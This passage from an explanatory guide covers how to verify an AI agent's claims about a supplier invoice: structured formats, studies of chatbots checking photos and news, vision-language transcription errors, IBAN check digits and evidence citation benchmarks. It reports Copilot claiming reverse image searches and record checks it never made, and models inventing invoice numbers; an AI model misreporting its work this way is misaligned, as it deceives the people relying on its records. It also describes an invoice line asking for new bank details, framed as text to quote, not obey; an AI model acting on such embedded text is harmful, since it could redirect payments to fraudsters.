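Companies increasingly have to use structured invoices. Germany has required businesses to be able to receive them from other domestic businesses since January 2025, and Belgium has required them for most domestic trade between businesses since January 2026. Many are sent over Peppol, a network of service providers that register their customers and pass invoices between them. This gives the recipient some evidence of who sent an invoice, which an email attachment often lacks.

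Some formats, such as Factur-X, put the data file inside a PDF so that people have a page to read. The page and the data can differ, so the agent's program should compare them and report any mismatch rather than silently pick one.

| Form of the invoice | What software can verify | Does the agent have to read the page? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan sent by email | The sender's domain, if the email has a signature | Yes, from pixels | Who made the document, and whether it is accurate |
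| Image with Content Credentials | Who signed the file's history, and whether the content has changed | Yes, from pixels | Whether the signed statements are true |
| Signed PDF | Who signed it, and whether anyone changed it later | Yes, from text or pixels | Whether the amounts and bank details are right |
| Structured invoice over a network | The format, the arithmetic and the registered sender | No | Whether the amounts and bank details are right |

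The last column never becomes empty, because a supplier can make an honest mistake in a validly signed invoice or charge for work it did not do. But for the invoice in the example, asking the supplier to send the structured version would remove more uncertainty than using a better model to read the scan.

### When AI does the checking

Journalism researchers have tested several versions of leaving this check entirely to a model, by showing it the document and asking whether it is genuine. The early results were poor.

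In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos" reports that across 280 queries, only 14 answers had the location, date and photographer all correct. The best model, GPT-5, did this just over a quarter of the time.

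Many of the errors arose because most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and then searched for those words, and the same description can fit thousands of pictures. Grok identified a photo of a flood in Valencia as Venice, Italy, partly because someone in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. Every model also called at least one real photo AI-generated, and the verdict sometimes changed when the researchers uploaded a screenshot instead of the picture itself.

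For anyone keeping records, the most serious failure was that Microsoft's Copilot reported checks it had not made. In one report, it claimed to have extracted camera data from a screenshot that had none, run three reverse image searches and consulted US copyright records. It then gave the wrong photographer, date and place. A company should therefore accept an agent's claim that it checked a source only when the record contains the search or validation result, saved by the program that ran the check.

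The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied a related problem in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact and opinion, and added editorial slant. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, compared with 20% for accuracy.

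These sourcing problems included missing sources, links to pages that did not exist, and real pages that did not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of the references "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research. In other cases the assistant quoted a real source but misidentified what kind of source it was. For example, Gemini presented lines from a satirical Radio France segment as evidence about Elon Musk. Asking about the programme's purpose would have caught that error, while checking the quotation against the transcript would have missed it.

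The 31% calls for caution for three reasons. It is an average that describes none of the assistants well, since Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and the other three had them in 15% to 24%. The questions also included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made Gemini more likely to name broadcasters it had not used. And the journalists were judging products that compete with their employers for readers. Still, in the BBC's own figures, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first round to 37% in this one.

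All the models in both studies are now old. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat its research regularly, but it was still relying on the same figures at a UN event in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Other organisations have run newer tests, with mixed results.

For their July 2026 test, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. This is a real improvement on 2025, but NewsGuard had already investigated these stories, and an agent reading a single supplier's invoice will find no published fact-check of it.

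Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested that harder situation by questioning models just before it published its own findings. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many about fake or wrongly captioned pictures. In one case, Grok cited a real document, a council's lease notice, as evidence for an unrelated political story. Some models corrected their answers after Full Fact published, while others repeated the error. Full Fact does not say how many answers were correct, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. OpenAI's objection supports giving a checker the original file.

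Good evidence seems to matter more than extra reasoning. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on their own knowledge scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reasoning added only 0.06, while carefully selected evidence helped more. For an accounts department, that evidence would be the contract, earlier invoices and the supplier record. The model can then look for differences between documents, which is much easier than judging from a picture whether an invoice is real.

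### Testing "the bank details are unchanged"

The agent's third claim about the invoice most needs an outside source. To test it, the agent needs a record of the details the company confirmed before this invoice arrived.

Finding no announcement of a change doesn't show that nothing changed. In the EBU study, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about a disputed gesture by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made it. An agent would make the same error if it found no message about new bank details and reported that the details had not changed.

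The check should run in this order:

1. The program takes the account number from the invoice and compares it, character by character, with the number in the supplier record.
2. It looks up who last changed that record, when, and on what evidence. A change based only on a recent email does not count as confirmation.
3. If the numbers differ, or the record has no reliable origin, the agent stops and asks a person to contact the supplier. That person uses a phone number from the signed contract or an earlier confirmed record, never one from the invoice or the email.
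4. The person records whom they spoke to, when, on what number, and which account number the supplier confirmed.

The supplier's portal can help if the agent opens it from an address the company saved earlier rather than a link in the email. The bank offers another check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer authorises a transfer. A match shows that the account belongs to someone of that name, but not that the supplier wants the company to use it, so this check can supplement the phone call but not replace it.

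If everything agrees, the agent can write a claim that someone else can test: "The account number on the invoice matches the one our accounts department confirmed with the supplier by phone on 12 March 2026." If the numbers differ, the accurate claim is "The invoice lists a different account number from the confirmed record." The agent can't know whether the supplier has changed banks until someone reaches the supplier.

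The invoice may include a line that appears to answer the agent's question, such as "Please note our new bank details and update your records". That line is evidence that someone wrote those words in the document. The agent takes its instructions from the department that gave it the task, so it should never treat the line as an instruction. It should quote the line in its report, leave the supplier record unchanged, and carry out the check as before.

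## Transcribing the text without changing it

Comparing the invoice's account number with the confirmed record only works if the agent has copied the number exactly. If it misreads a digit, someone phones the supplier for no reason. Worse, the agent may read a changed number as the familiar old one. The numbers then match, and nobody finds out that the supplier has switched banks or that someone tried to redirect the payment.

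### How OCR and vision-language models fail

Classical OCR programs find the lines of text on a page and match the shapes in them to characters, making little use of what the words mean. On a poor scan, they tend to produce obviously garbled text. In an example from *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), the OCR program PaddleOCR turned the date 7/6/2016 on a receipt into "7/0z018". When the researchers passed the text to a language model, it returned 7/02/2018, which is also wrong but looks like a valid date.

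A vision-language model combines the two steps. It writes text in small pieces and picks each piece by estimating how likely the possible continuations are, given the image and the text so far. The image usually determines the output when the print is sharp and the wording ordinary, but language patterns the model learned in training can outweigh the image if the print is faint or the wording odd. The model then produces fluent text that may not be on the page.

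Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested this with 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters by scrambling letters within words, substituting random characters or substituting similar-looking ones. They then asked 15 systems to transcribe the pages. All the altered text was sharp and legible, so any "correction" was an error. These are some of the English results for scrambled words:

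| System | Type | Extra errors per 100 words | Share of errors on scrambled words that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Classical OCR | 0.17 | 0% |
| docTR | Classical OCR | 0.12 | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General vision-language model | 0.13 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General vision-language model | 1.94 | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General vision-language model | 2.29 | 27.4% |
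| olmOCR-2-7B | Vision-language model trained for OCR | 3.42 | 58.6% |

Scrambling some words on a page also increased errors on the words left unaltered. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. Accuracy on clean pages did not predict this increase. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B were equally accurate on clean text, but the error rate on unaltered words rose 1.2-fold for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.3-fold for Qwen3.5-4B.

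To find out where the rewriting happens, Lee and colleagues highlighted single words and recorded Qwen3-VL-4B's internal activity as it read them. The model restored the original spelling of 20 out of 409 scrambled words. Rewriting depended on how far the scrambling had shifted the model's internal representation of the word, and 19 of the 20 rewritten words were in the quarter that had shifted least. The model never rewrote words of eight letters or more, or words made of random letters. A lack of attention did not cause the rewriting, because in several layers the model gave more attention to the scrambled word's part of the image than to the same word spelt correctly.

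Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters in printed text, the median error rates of five vision-language models rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 points for two classical engines. They also ran the models with and without the image to measure how much each piece of Greek output depended on it. When olmOCR-2-7B wrote a wrong but real word, the word often remained likely without the image. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so its wrong words seem to come more from misreading the image than from ignoring it.

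An account number has no familiar spelling for a model to restore, and Lee and colleagues left numbers out of their altered texts. But vision-language models also confuse characters with similar shapes. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) reports a tax amount of 2.32 misread as 4.32, and *OCR or Not?* (2026) reports a part number whose final letter I was misread as the digit 1. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes 34.6% of 260 errors on scanned cognitive tests to misread numbers and 13.8% to numbers the model invented.

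The test most similar to reading account numbers used ten-character product codes in 150 real documents. Lee and colleagues compared models that read the codes directly from page images with a two-step process, in which an OCR system transcribed the page and Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the codes. On a scale where 100% means finding every code and returning no wrong ones, the median score was 68.6% for the direct method and 93.5% for the two-step process. The comparison probably favors the two-step process, because the direct models were small and had to find the codes without using Claude. The best direct model still scored 93.8%.

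### What a low character error rate can hide

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its character error rate (CER). A program compares the transcript with a correct version and counts the fewest single-character changes that would make the two identical:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted characters, D the number of missing ones, I the number of extra ones, and N the length of the correct version.

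At a CER of 0.1%, a page of 2,000 characters contains two errors on average, which sounds harmless. But a German IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, has 22 characters, and the agent has to get all of them right. If each character has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²² ≈ 2.2%

A department that processes 1,000 invoices a month would then have about 22 wrong account numbers. In practice, errors cluster on bad scans, so the total may be lower, but an account number read from a bad scan is much more likely to be wrong.

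CER also gives a missing comma the same weight as a wrong digit in the total. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *When Low CER is Not Enough*. They ran classical OCR programs and vision-language models on 175 microfilmed archive pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Historians and human rights investigators use the archive to identify victims and reconstruct what happened to them.

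The vision-language models did better on character error rate (CER), the usual measure. Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median CER, 1.72%, while the best classical program, docTR, had 5.74%. But Qwen's mean was 11.17%, because it failed badly on a few pages. Some models also added people to lists of names, or replaced one person or country with another, often where the print was clearly legible. Such a swap changes only a few characters, so it hardly affects the CER, but it could put the wrong person in a police report.

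On these pages, classical OCR usually made more errors, though a reader has a better chance of noticing them, so it is not simply the safer choice. Training on similar documents also matters. In the study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, the most and least accurate systems on Arabic were both classical engines. Kraken, which was trained on similar books, had a median CER of 3.1%, while Tesseract, which was not, had a median CER of 24.6%.

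### Check digits, sums and a second reading

An ordinary program can catch many misread account numbers, because the two digits after an IBAN's country code are check digits calculated from the rest of the number. Suppose the invoice shows DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, a specimen number common in banking documentation. The program tests it as follows:

1. It moves the first four characters to the end.
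2. It replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, so DE becomes 1314. This gives 370400440532013000131489.
3. It divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1, and here it is.

If the agent misreads the 3 in "0130" as an 8, the remainder is 74 and the program rejects the number. The test catches any one wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. When several characters are wrong, about one number in 97 passes by chance. The test can't catch a correctly formed number that belongs to someone else, such as a fraudster or another supplier.

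Amounts have no check digits, but an agent can often check them by adding them up. If the invoice lists €3,800.00 plus €380.00 in tax, a total of €4,130.00 must be a misreading or a mistake by the supplier. Checking the sum won't catch a wrong date or invoice number, or two errors that cancel out.

Checking sums is also useless if the model calculated a number it was supposed to read. According to *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a study of receipts, models sometimes add up the items when the total isn't visible. That total matches the items because it was calculated from them.

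In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) studied this problem with cheques, which state the amount in figures and in words. A mismatch is a warning sign of fraud or error. They selected 243 cheques whose recorded amounts differed or for which the dataset lacked one amount. In one experiment, they asked models for the amount in figures from an image with the figures blacked out, and for the amount in words from the full image. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer for both on 73.7% of the cheques, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 49.0%. Choi and colleagues caution that a match does not prove copying, but the models had no figures to read. A bank that relied on comparing the two answers would have missed these mismatches.

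A second reading is most useful when it uses a different method. Asking the same model five times mainly catches random errors, since it may misread a digit the same way every time. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, scored readings of invoices and advertising order forms by combining evidence, including agreement with OCR and with a second model, image quality, the position of the value on the page, check digits and sums. They measured how often a correct reading scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' own confidence ratings reached 0.55 to 0.74, while the combined score reached 0.91 to nearly 1.

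With the combined score, a company could approve 49% to 72% of fields automatically, with errors in at most 10% of them. That is a big improvement on the models' own ratings, but a 10% error limit is far too lax for account numbers. For those, a company should require both readings to match exactly and the check digits to pass. Neither reader should see the other's answer or the number in the supplier record, because seeing either could influence what it reports.

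### When the scan itself is wrong

Two readers can agree and both be wrong if the image they read is wrong. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel describes finding such an error in July 2013, after scanning a construction plan on a Xerox machine. The scan showed a room's area as 14 square metres, although the smaller room next to it was labelled 22. He had switched OCR off, so the machine had changed the image itself, and the wrong numbers were sharp and neatly printed. In a cost table, it had changed a 65 to an 85.

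The cause was compression. To save space, the machine stored one copy of any patches of the page that seemed identical and reused it for the rest. When it matched a 6 to an 8, it replaced the 6 with the image of the 8. One machine made the same errors on every scan, so scanning the plan again would not have exposed them.

HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* reported Xerox's initial claim that numbers could change only if users had changed two settings. Within days, Kriesel reproduced the problem at the compression setting Xerox had recommended. On 12 August the company confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that affected all compression modes, and it had to provide a patch for hundreds of thousands of machines. In March 2015, Germany's information security agency banned JBIG2, the image format the machines used, for archiving,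 although Kriesel points out that the format also has a lossless mode and was not itself the cause.

Neither the capture program nor a hash can detect this kind of error. Checking the total might expose a wrong digit in an amount, and check digits might expose one in an account number. Otherwise someone has to compare the scan with the paper or with a copy that never went through the scanner. A company that scans its own invoices should use lossless compression.

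### Rules for marking and correcting text

Scholars who publish damaged texts had to solve a similar problem, because most of their readers never see the original. Since 1931, editors of ancient inscriptions and papyri have used the Leiden Conventions, signs that distinguish what is on the object from what the editor has added. A dot under a letter means the reading is uncertain. Square brackets mark lost text and contain either the editor's proposed restoration or, if the number of missing letters is known, one dot for each. The Text Encoding Initiative's standard for digital editions has separate labels for unclear, missing and supplied text, and lets an editor record an apparent error alongside its correction.

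Vision-language models don't separate transcription from correction by themselves. Gardella and colleagues found that one model corrected the misspelt Spanish word "avejas" but left "permamentes" as it was. A reader of that transcript can't tell whether a correctly spelt word was correct in the original. On an invoice, a misspelt supplier name may be a sign of forgery, and an unmarked correction would hide that sign.

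The scholarly rules translate into output rules for an agent fairly directly:

| What is on the page | What the agent should write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear text | The exact characters, including punctuation | "4.180,00", if the invoice uses the German format |
| A doubtful character | The likeliest reading, marked as uncertain, with the alternatives | "4.1[8?]0,00", possibly a 3 |
| Unreadable characters | One mark for each missing character, if the number is clear | "DE89 3704 0044 05[?][?] 0130 00" |
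| An apparent error | The text as printed, with any correction in a separate field | Printed: "31 November 2026"; suggested: "30 November 2026" |
| No such field | "Absent" | No invoice number on the page |
| A value worked out from other evidence | An empty transcription, with the value and reasoning in a separate field | Total not legible; items add up to €4,180.00 |

The last two rows follow *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). It recommends marking a field without visible support as absent, illegible or inferred, and does not count an inferred value as a successful transcription. The output format has to allow these labels. *From Recognition to Reasoning* reports that when a receipt had no invoice number, Gemini-3-Pro often made up a plausible one to fill the required field.

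Converting "4.180,00" to the number 4180.00 is also a change, even though it is usually correct. The program should do the conversion after transcription and keep both versions. Mistaking the period for a decimal point could turn €4,180.00 into €4.18.

If one digit of an IBAN is unreadable, a program can calculate it using the check digits, because only one value gives a remainder of 1. But this works only if all the other digits are right, so the result belongs in the field for inferred values until someone confirms it.

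### Getting a model to leave a gap

These rules depend on the model marking unreadable text instead of guessing, but telling it to do so doesn't ensure that it will. Gardella and colleagues told the models they tested not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they couldn't read it. In a patch with no recoverable text, most of the models still produced plausible words, which differed from model to model.

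Telling a model to copy typos exactly can reduce rewriting. When Lee and colleagues gave two models this instruction, the extra errors caused by altered text fell by roughly 30% to 50%, but one model's word error rate on clean text rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha et al., 2025) compared ways of deciding when a model should withhold an answer about text in images and videos. A decision counted as right if the model answered when it would have been correct or withheld an answer when it would have been wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the right decision only 43% of the time and Gemma3-12B only 50%, because they rarely said it. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity reached 75% and 73%, respectively. These classifiers require access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models generally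 don't offer. The classifiers also lost much of their advantage on kinds of data they had not been trained on.

Another option is to train the model itself. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, blurred or covered parts of identity cards, receipts and invoices. They then trained a model to copy clear characters, flag partly hidden ones that a person could still recognise, and leave a space for the rest. It scored 61.3 out of 100 on the unclear characters, compared with 36.1 for GPT-4o, and did about as well as before on ordinary documents. But GPT-4o scored 22.8 on the clear characters, so its low scores may partly reflect trouble with the unusual answer format. A space is also a poor way to mark an unreadable character in an account number, because it looks like normal formatting.

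A program outside the model can decide whether to accept a reading. In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a model read an image and four slightly shifted or resized copies, and accepted the answer only if the readings were consistent enough. In a test on 3,000 pictures of single words, this reduced a small model's extreme errors, mostly long runs of invented text, from 3.37% to 0.03% of accepted answers. The method accepted 89.5% of the answers and took about 4.5 times as long as a single reading. But only 76.7% of the accepted answers were exactly right, so a consistent reading can easily be wrong.

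For the invoice, the program should therefore use the two separate readings and the check digits to decide whether to accept the account number. If the readings disagree or the check fails, the agent should first zoom in on the full-size original. If that doesn't help, it should leave the gap marked and ask the supplier for a clean copy.

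## Tying each claim to a place in the source

Even with a perfect transcript, a checker has to find the characters on the page. The first page of the invoice shows €3,800.00, €380.00 and €4,180.00 within a few centimetres of each other. A useful citation points directly to the row with the total. The area it marks is called an evidence region, usually a rectangle given by the coordinates of two opposite corners.

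### How precise a citation should be

| Precision | Citation for the total | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | The supplier's PDF | The program can add it without the model's help | The checker has to search every page |
| Page | Page 1 of the PDF | Easy to get right, even for a scan | The page contains several amounts |
| Element | The table or row that contains the total | Includes the label next to the number | May cover much of the page |
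| Tight box | The characters "4,180.00" | Takes seconds to check | Leaves out the label, and a small error can cut off a digit |

For an amount such as a total, the best region to cite is usually the whole row, because the digits alone don't show what the number represents. The program can also store a tight box around the number within that row, so that the checker sees it highlighted next to its label.

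People often disagree about where a box should end. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li et al., 2026), a test of how well models cite evidence in PDFs, mentions an earlier dataset in which different annotators' boxes overlapped by only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. *CiteVQA* instead divides each page into elements with software, which draws nearly the same boundaries every time. Each element is a whole paragraph, table, figure or note, and the instructions forbid citing a single row of a table. Many invoices put all their amounts in one table, so a high score on this test wouldn't show that a model can pick out the total.

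### Measuring the overlap between two boxes

The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / (area of box A + area of box B − area of overlap)

Suppose the row with the total runs from (800, 1200) to (1100, 1240) on the page image. It is 300 pixels wide and 40 high, so its area is 12,000 square pixels. The agent's box is the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 250 × 40 = 10,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 10,000 / (12,000 + 12,000 − 10,000), or about 0.71.

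Researchers commonly count a citation as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. This can be misleading for small regions. If the agent's box covers the total and the two rows above it, the citation fails with an IoU of 0.33, although the checker can see everything needed. If the box covers the left two-thirds of the row, the citation passes with an IoU of 0.67, but the amount may be in the missing third. For the invoice, the program should also test whether the box contains every character that the claim quotes.

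### Four ways to produce a citation

**The model outputs coordinates.** This needs no extra software and works on anything visible, including a chart without text. But models use different conventions. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models give positions in pixels, while Qwen3 models use a scale from 0 to 1,000 for any image size. On a page image of 1240 × 1754 pixels, the pixel position (800, 1200) is (645, 684) on the 0 to 1,000 scale. A program that mistakes one scale for the other will highlight the wrong part of the page.

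**The model picks from numbered elements.** A program finds and numbers the elements, and the model answers with a number, so the box always fits a real element. This method suits the supplier's portal particularly well because a web page already has a tree of elements. On a scan, the program has to find them with OCR or layout software, and the model cannot cite anything that the software missed. In a variant, the model quotes the text and the program finds the matching element.

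**A program traces the answer through the model's attention.** Attention determines how much weight the model gives each piece of text or image while processing another piece. The program looks for the parts of the document that received the most weight. This saves time because the model doesn't have to write a citation. However, the program needs access to the model's internals, so the method is rarely an option with closed models.

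With each sentence, the model writes a record that names the source and the kind of support, so a checker can see which evidence belongs to which claim. Locating the region within the source still requires one of the other methods.

### Right answers with wrong citations

CiteVQA, published in May 2026, has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, averaging 40.6 pages each. About half of the questions come with one document and the rest with several, and some of the multi-document questions need evidence from more than one. Nearly 30% of the essential evidence is in tables, images or equations. Software and AI models produced the questions and reference citations. Human experts reviewed a sample of 200 and rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

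Each tested model had to answer the question and give the page and coordinates of its evidence. A judge model, which is a model that grades other models' output, marked the answer from 0 to 5. Under the strict score, a question counts as correct only if it meets two conditions:

1. The answer gets a mark of at least 4.
2. Either the judge gives the citations at least 4 for how well they support the answer, or the boxes match at least 60% of the essential elements with an IoU of 0.5 or more.

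These are some of the results:

| Model | Answer score | Essential pages cited | Essential elements matched | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 87.9% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 91.8% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model | 72.3 | 57.8% | 11.3% | 22.5% |

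The answer score is an average mark rescaled to 100, while the strict score is a share of questions, so the 28-point difference for GPT-5.4 is not the share of its correct answers that had bad citations. But the models rank very differently in the two columns. Qwen3.6-Plus scores about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on answers, yet a checker who followed Qwen's citations would usually end up in the wrong place.

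Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Wrong pages and wrong elements together accounted for 34.8% to 51.7% of them, depending on the model. Boxes around the right element but with imprecise edges accounted for only 1.0% to 5.0%. The remaining failures were wrong answers.

One question asked for the hourly rates in a contract's optional extension years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, evidently from the right price table, but cited a different one, which listed $145 where the answer had $170. A checker who looked only at the cited table would have concluded that the answer was wrong.

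The comparison between models is not entirely fair. The Gemini models received the PDFs directly and GPT-5.4 received full-size page images, but most of the open models received smaller ones. Image size affects citations more than answers. When Ma and colleagues halved the pixels per page, Qwen3-VL-235B's answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, while its strict score fell from 22.5% to 11.8%. An agent working from a reduced screenshot may therefore read a total correctly but be unable to mark its location. Qwen3-VL-235B was also the judge, although its average marks were within 0.16 points of human experts' on a five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash helped to assemble the reference evidence, which may have favoured the Gemini models. Laboratories have released stronger models since May, so 76% is not an upper limit for current systems.

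### Whether the coordinates are to blame

In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (July 2026) disputed the idea that open models cannot find their evidence. They suspected that many models can identify the passage they used but are bad at expressing its position in numbers.

Six open models were tested on 719 of CiteVQA's single-document questions in two ways. In one, the models wrote the coordinates of their evidence. In the other, they quoted the text they relied on, and software matched each quotation to a paragraph, table or figure in the document. For tables and figures, the models could quote a cell, caption or note.

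The six models matched between 25.9% and 46.9% of the essential elements when they cited the source with quotations, but none matched more than 8.1% when they used coordinates. Switching from coordinates to quotations lowered the share of correct answers without adequate citations from 82–97% to 39–65%, and answer quality hardly changed for five of the six models.

The new method also used additional software, so Liu and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from the software. They moved each coordinate box to the nearest-fitting element on its page, but the models still matched only 5.0% to 23.5%. They also searched with the question alone, using nothing the models had written. Averaged over the six models, this search matched 26.6% of the essential elements, compared with 3.6% for coordinates and 36.5% for quotations. The search software alone could therefore produce about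 70% of the improvement. The quotations added 13 to 19 percentage points for three of the models, but less than 3 points for two others.

Bad coordinates may still cause more failures than the 1% to 5% attributed to imprecise boxes, because that figure covers only near misses. If a model uses the right paragraph but writes coordinates for an empty part of the page, Ma and colleagues count it as a wrong element. Their figures show that the citations were wrong, which is what matters to a checker, but not that the models used the wrong evidence.

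The software matches every quotation to some element, even if the model invented the text. A chart with no caption has nothing to quote. The 719 questions came mostly from PDFs with usable text, so the results may not hold for large collections of scans. The software would need OCR text or a good visual match to handle the invoice.

Models can also learn to write coordinates. In *Look as You Think*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give a page and a box at each step of its reasoning. They first trained it on a few corrected examples, then rewarded it for correct answers and well-placed boxes. The share of answers whose final box overlapped the correct one by more than half rose from 0.8% to 57.8% on single Wikipedia pages, and from 1.0% to 41.4% when two irrelevant pages were added. Both tests used far fewer pages than a typical CiteVQA document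 contains.

DocAttriBench, published in September 2026, supports both findings. Each of its 10,535 test questions concerns a single page, so a model can't fail by choosing the wrong page. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best general-purpose open model tested, still got both the answer and the location right only 25.4% of the time, averaged over seven sources of questions. Training on the benchmark's separate training set raised the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B from 9.4% to 37.0%.

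Qwen3-VL-8B also located evidence better when De Grandis and colleagues gave it the correct answer and asked only for the location. Its average box score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary boxes, was about 15 out of 100 when it had to answer and locate the evidence together, and 29 when it only had to locate the evidence. A company could therefore ask for the region in a separate step, but the model may then find a region that fits the answer but had no part in producing it.

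DocAttriBench excludes questions whose evidence is spread over several regions. Its results therefore apply to a claim such as "the amount is €4,180.00", but not to a claim that an invoice matches an order.

### Finding the right page among many

A two-page invoice is easy to search, but a contract can run to 60 pages, and a long agent run can produce dozens of similar screenshots. In *AttriSwarm* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant pages to 245 CiteVQA questions. When a model read all the pages together, answer accuracy fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points as the number of added pages rose from 2 to 32.

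In their alternative, a lead agent breaks the question into smaller searches. Each page found goes to a separate agent, which sees only that page, decides whether it is relevant and marks the evidence. The lead agent then combines the results. With this arrangement, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. The page agents also work in parallel, so with 32 irrelevant pages the system took 16 seconds, about a fifth of the time a step-by-step search agent needed.

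Dividing the pages can improve or worsen the boxes, depending on the model. In a test on 1,175 CiteVQA questions, dividing the pages instead of reading ten together raised the average overlap with the correct regions from 11.9% to 16.2% for GPT-5.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overlap fell from 14.9% to 8.1%, even though its answers and choice of pages improved. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 11.8% to 26.4%, and to 32.7% after training for the two roles.

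These percentages are not comparable with CiteVQA's strict scores because Zhao and colleagues averaged the overlap itself, included evidence that was helpful but not essential, and had the system search for pages before reading them. But both studies found that choosing the right page is much easier than marking the right region on it. For the invoice, a company could reasonably trust a model to give the page number even if it wouldn't trust the same model to draw a box.

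### Tracing citations through attention

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026), another method published in July, takes citations from the model's attention instead of its written output. A model has many attention heads, components that each assign their own weights to the input. The method works in three steps:

1. It runs 90 example questions with known evidence through the model twice, once with the real evidence and once with material from another document in its place. It keeps the heads whose attention to that spot changes most.
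2. It uses the same examples to choose a threshold for text and another for images.
3. For a new document, question and answer, it averages the weights from the chosen heads and cites the passages and images that exceed the thresholds.

On Qwen3-VL-30B, this method produced better citations than asking the model to write them. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy and completeness, the score rose from 0.485 to 0.596 for evidence in text and from 0.617 to 0.776 for evidence in images. It also took 2.2 seconds per question instead of 15.7.

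However, the test set covers only 20 documents, and the method matches GPT-5.4 only on some kinds of evidence. When both used a search step, GPT-5.4 scored between 0.806 and 0.888 on text, while the attention method scored 0.665.

A more basic problem for scanned invoices is that the method gives each image a single score and cites the whole image. A scanned page is one image, so the citation would identify page 1 but not a location on it. A developer could examine the weights for smaller parts of the image, but the published results do not test this.

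### A source record for each sentence

An agent's answer may combine a web search, an OCR transcript and a calculation. A log lists all three but doesn't show which one supports which sentence. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, published in May, trained a model to write this information as it answers. For each sentence, it records:

- the sentence and its number
- the tool call that supplied the evidence, such as "OCR_1"
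- the passage or part of the image that it relied on
- the kind of support, which can be quotation, compression or inference

A program checks that the record has the right format and that every sentence has at least one source. Further checks test whether the tool call exists, whether the evidence came from that call, and whether the evidence supports the sentence in the stated way. Like GenProve, the text-only method described earlier, TRACER has no label for evidence that contradicts a claim.

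Training had two stages. The model first learned from examples, then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried several answers to each question and received a reward for each:

reward = A × T × (w₀ + w₁ × C)

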